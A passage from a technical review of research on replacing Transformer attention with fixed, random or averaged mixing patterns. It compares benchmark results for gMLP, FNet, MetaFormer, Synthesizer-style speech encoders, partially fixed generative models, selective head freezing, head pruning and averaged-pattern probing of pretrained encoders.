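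Liu et al. measured the effect of the multiplication in pretraining runs on 128-token texts. BERT reached a perplexity of 4.26, which rose to 5.64 when its attention scores depended only on the distance between tokens. A gMLP without multiplication reached 5.14, and adding the multiplication lowered this to 4.53 with no extra parameters. Splitting the vector as in step 2 lowered it to 4.35, though that model was slightly larger. So most of the advantage over a plain fixed mix comes from the multiplication, which reintroduces dependence on content.

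Although gMLP and BERT had similar perplexity, they did not perform equally well on every task. After full-length pretraining, gMLP was slightly better at judging sentiment (94.2% against 93.8%). But on SQuAD 2.0, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage or recognise that there is none, gMLP scored 70.1 and BERT scored 78.6, even though gMLP had 18% more parameters.

Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding one small attention head to each gating unit. The head uses vectors of 64 numbers, and each BERT layer has twelve heads of that size. The SQuAD 2.0 score rose to 80.9, above BERT's. The researchers found that on sentence pairs, the added heads mainly linked words in one sentence to words in the other.

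A much larger gMLP also closed the gap without any attention, scoring 82.1 with 941 million parameters, compared with 81.0 for a BERT with 336 million. Liu et al. infer that a larger model can always make up for missing attention, but they tested too few model sizes to establish that. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one can change with scale.

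### Image classifiers with no mixing at all

Image Transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. They are usually tested on ImageNet, where the model must assign each image to one of 1,000 categories. gMLP classified 79.6% of images correctly, compared with 79.8% for DeiT, an ordinary Transformer of about the same size. How much of this accuracy can be attributed to mixing depends on the no-attention baseline used for comparison.

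Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, tested several mixing steps in one small network. Its accuracy was 74.3% with no mixing step, 75.8% with frozen random matrices, and 77.2% with a plain average over each patch's immediate neighbours. Without feed-forward layers, accuracy was only 5.7%. They conclude that the overall design, with its feed-forward layers and residual connections, matters more than the mixing step.

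Attention also gave a clear benefit in their experiments. Replacing averaging with attention in the last two of the network's four stages raised accuracy to 81.0%. Measured against that model, averaging recovers 2.9 of 6.7 points, or 43%, and random mixing recovers 22%. These shares are somewhat too low as estimates for the mixing step itself, because the model with attention has 39% more parameters.

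The 74.3% is not a true no-attention baseline either, because each stage of the network begins with a convolution, a learned filter that combines neighbouring parts of the image. Patches therefore exchange information even when the mixing step does nothing. In the follow-up *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, Yu, Si and colleagues (2022) built a model with DeiT's layout but neither a mixing step nor these repeated convolutions. It scored 68.2%, or 75.4% with four convolutions added in front.

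A model that processes every patch in isolation and pools the results at the end keeps 85% of DeiT's accuracy. gMLP recovers 11.4 of the 11.6 points between this baseline and DeiT, or 98%. The exact share is uncertain because the two models come from different papers with similar but not identical training. Still, fixed mixing seems to provide nearly everything that attention adds to an ordinary image classifier of this size. The 2022 follow-up reports that random mixing reaches 81% in its largest model, but this is weak evidence for random mixing because the same model reached 80.4% with no mixing step.

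### Speech

In *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) applied Synthesizer's randomly initialized attention patterns, learned in training, to speech. Their encoder learned to reconstruct masked stretches of recordings, and small classifiers then used its output to identify speakers and phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

The patterns' starting values strongly affected accuracy. Wu and colleagues modelled the starting patterns of their twelve heads on those they had seen in an ordinary speech encoder. Five heads put their weight on the current moment or on one up to two steps away, two had weights that rose or fell steadily across the recording, and five started from small random numbers. Training could then adjust all twelve. With these starting patterns, the encoder identified the speaker from a single short slice of audio 98.6%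 of the time, compared with 98.2% for ordinary attention and 88.7% for patterns that started entirely random.

On phonemes, the same encoder reached 61.6%, against 64.6% for the ordinary encoder. Classifiers working on the raw audio features got 52.5%, so the fixed patterns kept 75% of what the ordinary encoder added. With a slightly larger classifier, that share falls to 65%. The fixed patterns may have kept even less of what attention itself added, since the raw features lack the whole encoder and not just its attention. The title's "expressive enough" fits the speaker results better than the phoneme results, possibly because the speaker stays the same throughout a recording, so averaging over neighbouring moments does little harm, while phonemes change quickly. The fixed patterns cut running time by about 20%.

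### Which tasks lose most

The three text models have different mixing steps but lose points on similar tasks. The table gives the difference in points from the attention model in the same paper.

| Task | Input | Synthesizer (random, trained) | FNet | gMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment | one sentence | −1.0 | +2 | +0.4 |
| CoLA: is it grammatical? | one sentence | −11.9 | −4 | |
| QQP: same question? | two questions | −2.5 | −4 | |
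| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | question and passage | −4.1 | −11 | |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from the other? | two sentences | −7.1 | −12 | −1.9 |
| MRPC: same meaning? | two sentences | −7.7 | −7 | |
| STS-B: how similar? | two sentences | about −15 | −10 | |
| RTE: like MNLI | two texts | −17.7 | −6 | |
| SQuAD 2.0: find the answer | question and passage | | | −8.5 |

Apart from CoLA, every loss of more than four points is on a task with two texts. This fits the explanation that fixed mixing fails at matching one part of the input against another, but the pattern has exceptions. Deciding whether two questions are the same costs little, perhaps because their main topic words settle many cases. And CoLA has only one sentence, though grammar also involves matching, for example a verb with its subject. (The two papers score CoLA on different scales, so its two losses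 aren't directly comparable.)

A lack of fine-tuning data may also contribute to the losses. Synthesizer loses most on CoLA, MRPC, STS-B and RTE, which all have small training sets, and a model may need more examples to learn a workaround for the missing comparisons. MNLI is better evidence for the matching explanation because Synthesizer and FNet lose far more on it than on the sentiment task, even though MNLI has more training examples.

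Stronger evidence comes from changing the models. gMLP's question-answering score recovered after small attention heads were added, and those heads linked the two texts. The dense Synthesizer computes each token's weights from that token's content alone, without comparing tokens. It scored 77.4% on MNLI, no better than the 77.6% of the fixed pattern, so for this task input-dependent weights are not enough if they ignore the content of other tokens.

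*WNet* (Salama, Youssef and Diab, 2026) repeats part of the comparison with small four-layer models trained in the same way on the same data. Its classifiers average over all positions, which avoids the blind baseline in FNet. In a preliminary run, a model in which each token exchanges information with only one neighbour matched BERT on sentiment (80.2% against 79.7%). On MNLI it scored 49.6%, compared with 54.4% for BERT and 46.8% for FNet. FNet mixes information across the whole text, so its lower score suggests that doing so isn't enough by itself to help a model relate two sentences.

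Salama and colleagues also show that short experiments can easily mislead. After 500 training steps, a model with no mixing had a slightly lower pretraining loss than BERT (7.921 against 7.946), because all the models were still learning little more than word frequencies.

### What became of these designs

None of these encoders replaced attention in general-purpose models, and some of their successors made the mixing depend on the input again. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes HyperMixer, which uses the design of MLP-Mixer but generates the mixing weights from the current input. One version of WNet combines several fixed mixes in proportions that depend on the token.

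Research on large language models has mostly moved on to other changes. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests twenty modifications introduced since 2021 in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and ten of them again at 3 billion. The modifications include alternatives to the softmax, new residual connections and new activation functions, none of which fixes the attention patterns. The paper also notes that pretraining perplexity does not reliably predict performance on later tasks, which was also the case for gMLP on SQuAD.

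Fixed mixing has stayed in use longer in small, specialised models. *VeloxNet* (2026) uses gMLP's gating unit in image classifiers for embedded devices, where the unit needs few parameters if the image has already been reduced to a small grid. In *STAMP* (2025), an adapter with under a million parameters performed better on all four datasets with gMLP-style mixing than with Transformer mixing. *Visual Attention Network* (2022) points out that gMLP can process only images of a fixed size, because its mixing matrix has one row and one column per position. This limitation matters less in a device that always receives the same kind of input.

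Some recent work extends fixed mixing to models that generate text. The original FNet can't generate text because every position draws on later tokens. *CNet* (2026) introduces a Fourier mixing step that uses only earlier tokens and requires about as much computation as the original. *Toeplitz MLP Mixers are Low Complexity, Information-Rich Sequence Models* (2026) reports competitive training efficiency and fast text generation without attention.

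## Generative language models with fixed attention in some or all layers

Generative language models usually have no cross-attention, so their self-attention also has to do the lookups that older translation models could leave to cross-attention. Generative models with fixed mixing are fairly easy to build. *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024) masks MLP-Mixer's mixing matrices so that no position draws on a later one. But fixing every attention pattern roughly doubles perplexity in the best-controlled test, while fixing a quarter of the heads or half of the layers barely changes it.

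### Fixed patterns in every layer

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained 24-layer language models with 500 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. Two models compute their queries and keys from a fixed sequence of either random vectors or web text. This sequence passes through the same layers as the real input, so the attention patterns still change during training. Another model serves as a no-attention baseline because it replaces attention with a feed-forward network of equal size, which passes no information between tokens.

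| Measure | Ordinary attention | Fixed (web text) | Fixed (random vectors) | No mixing | Recovered shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on seven tasks | 51.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 84% and 67% |
| WikiText perplexity | 38.1 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 993.5 | 78% and 75% |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 134 | 19,578 | 6,402 | about 100,000 | about 25% and 40% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 22.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 6% and 6% |

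The shares for perplexity are calculated from its logarithm, the loss. If they were calculated from perplexity itself, the WikiText shares would be 96% and 95%, because the baseline perplexity is so high that the difference between 38 and 85 barely affects the shares.

Even without that distortion, the recovered shares range from 6% to 84% for the same models. Average accuracy is the least reliable of the four measures. Random guessing scores 39.9%, so ordinary attention is only 12 points better than chance, and on some tasks it is no better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, ordinary attention gets 56.6%, while always giving the more common answer would get 62.2%. The model without mixing gets 37.8% on BoolQ, exactly the score for always giving the less common answer. If it had always given the more common answer, its average across tasks would be 43.5%, and the recovered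 shares would fall to 77% and 54%.

Results on WikiText and LAMBADA differ because the two benchmarks test different things. WikiText perplexity averages over every token in a set of Wikipedia articles, and many of these tokens are largely predictable from the neighbouring words. LAMBADA tests only the last word of each passage, and it uses passages where people can guess that word from the whole text but not from the final sentence alone. The word has often appeared earlier in the passage, so a model that can look it up has a great advantage. Accuracy makes the gap look even wider than perplexity does, because raising the probability of the right word doesn't improve accuracy unless that word becomes the model's top prediction.

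Context length has a similar effect within WikiText. With 128 tokens of context, the random-vector model recovers 84% of what attention adds, and with 2,048 tokens it recovers 75%. The longer context lowers the loss by 0.61 with ordinary attention but by only 0.23 with fixed patterns. A fixed pattern can collect information from distant tokens, but it can't pick out the one that matters for a particular text.

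Making the weights depend on the input does not help much by itself. Xue and colleagues tested a variant that computed queries and keys from the text's plain word vectors, before any layer had added information about the context. This variant reached a perplexity of 79.9 on WikiText, no better than the fixed web-text pattern, and scored 3.3% on LAMBADA. This is probably because such a model can't form induction heads. To find what followed an earlier "Mr", a head needs keys that record which word came before each token, and a plain word vector doesn't contain that information.

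The random-vector model still performs much worse than ordinary attention with 1.7 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. Its WikiText perplexity is 54.9, compared with 27.6 for ordinary attention, and its LAMBADA accuracy is 3.8%, compared with 28.9%.

### Alternating fixed and ordinary layers

The results differ when only every other layer has fixed patterns. In these models, the twelve even-numbered layers use ordinary attention, and the odd-numbered layers use one of the replacements.

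| Odd-numbered layers | Average accuracy | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Fixed (web text) | 52.6% | 38.5 | 20.3% |
| Fixed (random vectors) | 49.8% | 39.3 | 22.0% |
| No mixing | 48.7% | 45.8 | 20.8% |

The last row is the right baseline here, because twelve layers of ordinary attention are enough for a perplexity of 45.8 and nearly all of the LAMBADA accuracy, even if the other twelve layers move no information between tokens. Relative to this baseline, the fixed patterns recover 94% and 83% of the improvement that attention in the odd layers adds on WikiText. They seem to be good substitutes for attention except in lookups, which the even layers can do. The result also holds at 1.7 billion parameters, where the alternating random-vector model has a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 27.6 for ordinary attention.

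Xue and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which is that the ordinary layers keep training stable. They found that the scores entering the softmax stay smaller in alternating models. This explanation fits another of their variants well, because its scores exceeded 1,000 and training failed when every layer used it. It is less convincing for the fixed patterns, which train without trouble on their own and fail mainly at LAMBADA.

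They also skipped the odd layers in trained alternating models to see whether those layers contribute anything. Perplexity rose to about 20,000 for the random-vector model and 200,000 for the web-text model. This shows that the layers are necessary, but not that their fixed patterns are, because perplexity also rose to about 200,000 for the model without mixing, whose odd layers have no such patterns.

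The model needs ordinary, input-dependent attention in fewer than half of its layers. Xue and colleagues tried nine layouts for the random-vector patterns and found WikiText perplexities of around 40 for most of them, including one with ordinary attention in only six of the 24 layers. Whether the ordinary layers were at the top, at the bottom or spread out made little difference. With ordinary attention in the last layer alone, performance on most tests was still comparable to the full model's, but LAMBADA accuracy dropped to zero, a failure that perplexity alone would not have revealed.

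Many current language models also keep ordinary attention in only a few layers. According to *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), Jamba has one attention layer for every seven layers of another type, and about 8% of Nemotron-H's layers have attention. The same paper cites a comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a model with 7% attention layers beat a Transformer on all twelve standard tasks. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) describes alternating between layer types as the dominant way to design such models.

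These models are not evidence for fixed patterns, though, because their other layers are mostly Mamba layers, whose mixing depends on the input. A Mamba layer reads the text token by token and keeps a running summary, and the current token affects what it stores or forgets. The placement of attention layers also seems to matter more in these models. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* reports that the only study to vary placement found attention most useful in the middle layers, while attention in the early layers gave worse results than using a single layer type throughout.

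### Choosing heads by how much they vary

Fixing whole layers treats all their heads alike, although some may need the input much more than others. Li and colleagues developed a method, Selective Attention Freezing, that picks individual heads. They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads on 2.5 billion tokens. Halfway through, they paused training, ran 32 texts of 4,096 tokens through the model and recorded every head's attention pattern on each text. They then ranked the heads by how much their patterns varied:

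```
score = 1 / ((N − 1) · T²) · Σ ‖Aₙ − Ā‖²     over all N texts
```

Aₙ is the head's pattern on text n, Ā is the average of its patterns, T is the number of tokens, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The 36 heads with the lowest scores used fixed patterns for the second half of training.

The fixed pattern for each head is its average, and there is a simple reason for that choice. For any fixed pattern P, the difference A − P is the sum of A − Ā and Ā − P. When one squares this sum and averages over texts, the cross term disappears, because A − Ā averages to zero. This leaves

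```
average of ‖A − P‖²  =  average of ‖A − Ā‖²  +  ‖Ā − P‖²
```

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero only if P is the average. So the average is the fixed pattern closest to the computed ones, and the remaining error is the variance that the score measures.

In the three-token example, the average of the two computed rows at "cats" (0.44, 0.41 and 0.15) has a mean squared error of 0.085. An even spread of one third each has an error of 0.136. The difference, 0.051, is the squared distance between the even spread and the average.

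A small error in a head's weights can still affect the model's predictions a great deal if the head's values are large. Li and colleagues therefore also tried scoring heads by how much the network's vectors change when a head gets its fixed pattern. Fixing the heads chosen this way raised perplexity by 4.1% at first, compared with 5.1% for the heads chosen by weight error. But after the second half of training their increase was the larger one, at 0.79% against 0.67%, so how much a change hurts a trained model is a poor guide to how well the model will adapt to it.

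### Storing a pattern as two lists

An averaged pattern for 4,096 tokens has nearly 17 million entries. Li and colleagues approximate it with two lists of 4,096 numbers each. One list, α, holds a preference for each position in the text, and the other, ρ, holds a preference for each distance between two tokens. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j, or to itself, is

```
P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Z(i)
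```

where Z(i) is the total that makes the row add up to 1.

Suppose exp(α) is 2 for the first position and 1 for all others, and exp(ρ) is 3 for a distance of one token and 1 for other distances. This head gives extra weight to the first token of the text and the previous token. At the fourth token, the products for the four positions are 2 × 1, 1 × 1, 1 × 3 and 1 × 1. They add up to 7, so the weights are 2/7, 1/7, 3/7 and 1/7. At the second token, the first token is also the previous one, so its product is 2 × 3 and it gets 6/7 of the weight.

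At the halfway point, this form fitted the averages of 118 of the 144 heads closely enough for use. Replacing the full averages with it changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%. Letting the two lists keep learning lowered perplexity by only 0.01% and made each training step 12% slower, so patterns that keep adapting offer little benefit.

The details of the patterns hardly matter at this rate. Li and colleagues also filled the two lists with random numbers. In a single run with a quarter of the heads fixed, this raised perplexity by about 0.77%, compared with 0.66% for the averages. With half of the heads fixed, the increases were about 3.2% and 2.6%. The two kinds of pattern may not differ much in practice, because the heads that vary least spread their weight widely, and random preferences over thousands of positions also amount to a rather uneven average of the whole text.

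### Costs and savings

| Parameters | Context (tokens) | Perplexity, 25% of heads fixed | Perplexity, 50% of heads fixed | Training speed, 25% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 4,096 | +0.77% | +2.49% | +5.6% and +11.9% |
| 124 million | 8,192 | +0.58% | +2.06% | +3.0% and +10.1% |
| 124 million | 16,384 | +0.45% | +1.79% | +2.5% and +7.0% |
| 1 billion | 8,192 | +0.51% | +2.03% | +6.8% and +16.7% |

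Fixing some heads raises perplexity slightly, and the increase does not grow with model size or context length. Fixing half of the heads instead of a quarter roughly triples or quadruples the increase, presumably because the additional heads include some whose patterns vary more. After fine-tuning, the small models' accuracy on three tasks changed by less than 0.8 percentage points. The result on one of these tasks, answering questions about long documents, is weak evidence because even ordinary attention scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

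The savings are modest too. A fixed head needs no queries, keys or softmax, but it still computes the weighted sum of its values, which takes time proportional to the square of the text length. The speed gains in the table apply only after the replacement. In the larger model, fixing a quarter of the heads halfway through training shortens the whole run by about 3%. The model read long prompts 9% to 12% faster when it processed many at once, but a single prompt of 4,096 tokens took slightly longer than with ordinary attention.

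The faster training doesn't make up for the loss in quality. When Li and colleagues gave all their small models the same training time instead of the same number of tokens, the models with fixed heads processed more text but still had a perplexity 0.46% higher than those with ordinary attention. At this size, ordinary attention is still the better choice for someone who wants the best model for a given budget.

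### Whether the heads matter at all

An increase of less than 1% could mean that the fixed patterns do almost the same thing as the computed ones, or that the model hardly needs these heads. The second explanation is plausible because researchers have removed heads from Transformers since 2019, often with little effect.

Li and colleagues tested this by removing the heads they had fixed. They also fixed randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. The table shows the increase in perplexity over ordinary attention, averaged over three training runs. These runs use a different data order from those above, so the figures differ slightly.

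| What happens to the heads | Equal tokens, 25% | Equal tokens, 50% | Equal time, 25% | Equal time, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance heads fixed | 0.66% | 2.50% | 0.46% | 1.9% |
| Low-variance heads removed | 0.81% | 3.03% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| Random heads fixed | 1.28% | 3.63% | 1.24% | 2.8% |

With equal numbers of tokens, fixing heads is only slightly better than removing them. Relative to the model with the heads removed, the fixed patterns recover 0.15 of 0.81 points, or 18%, and they also recover 18% with half of the heads. Perplexity therefore hardly rises mainly because the rest of the model can make up for the loss of these heads. Fixing randomly chosen heads does more harm than removing the low-variance ones, so the choice of heads matters more than whether they keep a pattern.

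For the same training time, removing heads works better than giving them fixed attention patterns. The model doesn't have to compute values for the removed heads, so it can train on more text. With a quarter of its heads removed, its perplexity is almost the same as that of a model with ordinary attention.

Low variance isn't even the best criterion for removal. Michel and colleagues had proposed a more direct one in 2019. It multiplies a head's output by a gate g, which is 1 in the unchanged model, and measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the gate:

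```
importance = average over texts of |∂loss / ∂g|
```

Li and colleagues applied this score to small models after 5,000 training steps, then trained them for another 2,500. Ordinary attention reached a perplexity of 22.56. Removing the 36 least important heads gave 22.87, fixing the 36 heads with the lowest variance gave 22.92, and removing those same low-variance heads gave 23.02. In the model with 1 billion parameters, fixing heads did better than removing the least important ones (12.51 against 12.53), but the difference is tiny and the comparison rests on one training run.

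In another run, they trained a small model that never had the low-variance heads. It reached 22.68, compared with 23.05 for the model that lost them after 5,000 steps. Much of the harm from removing the heads therefore seems to arise because the model has learned to rely on them, not because it needs them. Voita and colleagues found the opposite in translation. Their model with 26 of its 144 heads left scored 28.9 BLEU after pruning, and 28.4 when they trained the same layout from scratch. The results may differ because Voita and colleagues removed far more heads, and a model with so few may need to start training with more to learn to use them well.

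### What earlier pruning studies add

In an older study, Michel and colleagues removed 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT without retraining the models or noticeably harming them. Scores fell sharply when they removed more. Many more heads can be removed if the model is trained further: Voita and colleagues kept only four of 48 encoder heads and stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model on film subtitles.

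Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed randomly chosen heads and then continued training. A translation model lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60% of its heads removed and less than one point with 75% removed. BERT lost less than 1% accuracy on average with half of its heads removed. Whether the removed heads came from layers that earlier work had identified as important made no consistent difference to the translation model. BLEU and task accuracy are coarse measures that would probably not show a difference of 0.6% in perplexity, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that random selection doubles the performance loss from fixing heads.

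These studies found that well over a quarter of the heads are dispensable, so the small loss from fixing a quarter of them is weak evidence that fixed patterns can replace input-dependent attention. The alternating models of Xue and colleagues are better evidence, because their fixed patterns recover most of the performance lost when the same layers have no mixing.

A head with a steady pattern is not necessarily one that the model can spare. When Voita and colleagues progressively removed heads, those that attend to a neighbouring word were among the last to go, along with those that follow grammatical relations. A head that always attends to the previous token does not need the input to set its weights, yet the model depends on it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that heads that put most of their weight on the first token, as a way of doing nothing, are redundant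 and mostly in the higher layers. By contrast, most of the heads that Li and colleagues fixed are in the first four of the twelve layers, and on average the fixed heads give the first token 0.02% of their weight.

Whether a head can be removed without harm also depends on the test. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved by 0.92, but the number of memorised passages it could reproduce fell by 91.5%. Chowdhury chose the heads using the same Wikipedia benchmark, so the improvement may not carry over to other text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) cites a similar case in Llama-2-7B, where the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code.

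Averages can also hide the importance of single heads. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing one head often improves a model's answers to mathematics problems, but that removing a particular head in the first layer brings performance close to zero.

### Recall with a quarter of the heads fixed

The best evidence that fixed heads are still useful comes from associative recall. Li and colleagues briefly trained their small late-intervention models on 512-token sequences with eight key-value pairs, and all of them learned to return the right value more than 99% of the time. The researchers then tested them on sequences of the same length with more pairs. With 64 pairs, the model with fixed heads got 54% right, compared with 26% for ordinary attention, 29% with the same heads removed, and 27% with the least important heads removed. It beat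 both pruned models in all three training runs whenever there were 24 pairs or more.

The fixed heads cannot be doing the lookup, because the right position depends on the key in the query. The 108 heads that still compute their weights must do it. The fixed heads may give the other heads a stable summary of the context, or they may only prevent the model from fitting all its heads to sequences with exactly eight pairs. The second possibility would explain why the model outperforms not only the pruned models but also ordinary attention.

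The advantage is also rather fragile. Models whose heads became fixed at the halfway point reached 28% accuracy with 64 pairs, against 24% for ordinary attention. Fixing heads gave no benefit on longer sequences with the same eight pairs. With 4,096 tokens, the model with fixed heads scored 89.7%, slightly below ordinary attention (90.4%) and both pruned models. When Li and colleagues intervened in a model that had already learned the task, removing heads at first worked better than fixing them, with 61% against 49% on 32 pairs. After 500 more training steps, fixing was slightly ahead, with 58% against 57%.

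### Fixing heads without further training

Nearly all of these results depend on the training that follows the intervention. In the small model, fixing a quarter of the heads raises perplexity by 0.66% to 0.72% when done between 25% and 60% of the way through training. The increase is 0.94% at 75% of the way through and 8.2% at the end.

This is partly because a late change leaves the model less time to adapt, and partly because it does more immediate damage. Perplexity immediately rises by 2.7% when the change is made a quarter of the way through training, and by 8.0% when it is made at the end. Evidently a model comes to rely more on the variation in its attention weights as it learns, even in the heads where those weights vary least. Michel and colleagues saw a different trend when they removed heads from a small translation model. In the first two epochs of training, every head was about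 equally important. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score.

Li and colleagues also fixed heads in Qwen3-4B, an already trained language model with 1,152 heads, without training it further. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks fell by 0.4 percentage points with 10% of the heads fixed, 1.8 points with 20%, and 4.8 points with 30%. The choice of heads mattered even more than in the small models. Choosing heads by a related score, which measures variation by the relative change in the weights instead of the squared difference, lowered accuracy by 3.3, 12.1 and 12.4 points at the same percentages.

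There is no pruning control for Qwen3-4B, so it is unclear whether the fixed patterns helped or whether the model would have performed as well with those 10% of heads removed. With 30% of the heads fixed, accuracy on BoolQ fell by 11.3 points, from 84.5% to 73.1%, while accuracy on each of the other four tasks fell by no more than five. BoolQ is the only one of the five that requires answering a question about a given passage. Encoders with fixed mixing also lost the most on tasks that involve relating one text to another.

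## Trained models whose attention is replaced by an average

A model trained with computed attention patterns may come to depend on them even if it could have learned to work without them. Hassid and colleagues measured this dependence by replacing every pattern in six trained text encoders with its average, without training the encoders further. The average loss was only 8%, but this is less impressive given that RoBERTa-base, one of the six, keeps 78% of its average score even when its attention heads contribute nothing.

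### Averaging each head's pattern

Hassid and colleagues call their method PAPA, short for "Probing Analysis for PLMs' Attention" (a PLM is a pretrained language model). They average each head's attention patterns over a task's training texts, ignoring the labels.

Averaging attention entry by entry makes sense only if a position means the same thing in every text. The separator token, which receives much of the attention in these encoders, normally comes right after the last word, so its position varies with text length. Hassid and colleagues therefore moved it to the very end of the input, after the padding that fills short texts up to a set length of 64 to 256 tokens. In sentence pairs, they also put the separator between the sentences exactly in the middle, so that a fixed pattern could always attend to both separators. With an ordinary layout, the averaged patterns would probably perform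 worse, since about 40% of those in RoBERTa-base put most of their weight on separators or on the token that opens the text.

About 90% of the averaged patterns also have a visible diagonal, meaning that tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. Clark and colleagues had found similar shapes in BERT. The averages depend little on the texts used to compute them. No score changed by more than 0.01 when Hassid and colleagues used averages from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, on the other five tasks.

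To test an encoder, they froze all its parameters and trained only a small classifier, called a probe, on its outputs. For tasks about whole sentences, the probe takes a learned weighted average of the token vectors in each layer, joins the results from all layers and passes them through a two-layer network. For tasks that label each word, it uses that word's vectors from all layers. Fine-tuning the encoder would have let it adapt to the fixed patterns, making the result a weaker measure of how much the original model used its attention. The probe can still adapt somewhat by drawing on whichever layers the replacement damaged least, including the lowest ones, where each vector still mostly describes a single word.

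### What survives in six encoders

The six encoders are the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model whose attention scores also depend on the distance between tokens. Each base version has 144 attention heads, and each large version has 384. Four of the tasks are from GLUE, and the other two are named-entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging.

Hassid and colleagues give exact scores for RoBERTa, including a version whose heads all output zero. The RoBERTa-base results below use that version as the no-attention baseline.

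| Task | Full attention | Averaged patterns | Heads zeroed | Share of score kept | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is it grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 66% | 58% |
| MRPC: same meaning? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 96% | 40% |
| SST-2: sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 96% | 64% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from the other? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 88% | 25% |
| Recognising names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 97% | 91% |
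| Tagging parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% | 100% |

The averaged patterns keep at least 88% of the score on every task except CoLA, but the share of attention's own contribution that they recover ranges from a quarter to all of it. The share is highest for recognising names and parts of speech, which depends mostly on a word and its neighbours. It is lowest on two tasks that require comparing two sentences, the kind of task on which the encoders trained with fixed mixing also lost most. On sentiment, however, those encoders came within a point of their attention models or beat them, while RoBERTa, which was not trained with fixed patterns, loses four points.

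The MRPC figure is very imprecise because the scores have only two decimals. If 0.82 is rounded from a value between 0.815 and 0.825, and the other two scores are rounded the same way, the true share could be from 20% to 60%. The same calculation gives 17% to 33% for MNLI. MRPC is also a poor test because some encoders with averaged patterns score barely higher than a model that always gives the same answer.

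The drop in CoLA's score from 0.47 to 0.31 is a loss of 34%. This contradicts Hassid and colleagues' claim that replacing all patterns never lowers performance by more than 20%, unless they mean each model's average over the tasks. RoBERTa-large loses even more on CoLA, falling from 0.53 to 0.34. Percentage losses are more informative on CoLA than on the other tasks, because CoLA is scored by a correlation on which guessing gets zero, while even a poor model scores well above zero on the others.

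The recovered shares could be too low because, as Hassid and colleagues point out, some other fixed patterns might do better than the averages. They could also be too high, because deleting a trained model's heads probably hurts it more than training it without attention would have. Except in the MNLI case described earlier, zeroing the heads instead of letting each token draw only on itself changes the share by five points or less.

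### Why hand-written patterns do worse

Not every reasonable fixed pattern does as well as the averages. Hassid and colleagues gave every head of RoBERTa-base the same hand-written pattern, in which a token attends most to itself and less to tokens further away, with weights falling as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. On the four sentence tasks, the encoder did no better than with its heads zeroed, apart from a difference of 0.01 on MRPC. On recognising names, it scored 0.77, recovering 57% of attention's contribution, compared with 91% for the averages. On parts of speech, it recovered half.

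A hand-written pattern that mixes in neighbouring words is thus enough for part of what these encoders do with single words, but the sentence tasks need something that the averaged patterns have and the hand-written one lacks, possibly differences between heads. A trained head's value vectors suit the positions it usually attends to, so a head that usually attends to the separator or the next word gets the wrong input when its attention is spread over all nearby tokens. Translation models trained with hand-written patterns avoid this mismatch.

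Hassid and colleagues also trained the fixed patterns together with the probe, starting either from the averages or from the hand-written pattern. Training from the averages raised the MNLI score from 0.69 to 0.72 and the recovered share from 25% to 50%, but changed little on the other tasks. With training from the hand-written pattern, the encoder reached only 0.68 on MNLI and 0.78 on names, so brief training did not find patterns as good as the averages. Hassid and colleagues note that the comparison with full attention is slightly unfair to the original model, because none of its internal parameters were trained on the task.

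### Replacing only half of the heads

To find the heads that need the input least, Hassid and colleagues mixed each head's computed pattern A with its average C in a proportion λ that the encoder could learn:

```
B = λ · A + (1 − λ) · C
```

If the computed weight on a word is 0.8 and the average weight is 0.2, the head uses 0.5 when λ is 0.5 and 0.26 when λ is 0.1. Each λ starts at 0.5 and is trained along with the probe. Hassid and colleagues then removed the mixing, replaced the computed weights with the average weights in the heads with the lowest λ, and trained a new probe with all other heads unchanged.

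Almost every encoder did about as well as before with half of its heads fixed this way, and some, including BERT-base and DeBERTa-large, scored higher. On MNLI, RoBERTa-base did better when Hassid and colleagues replaced the heads with the lowest λ first than when they replaced heads at random or layer by layer from either end. It did worst when they started with the heads that had the highest λ.

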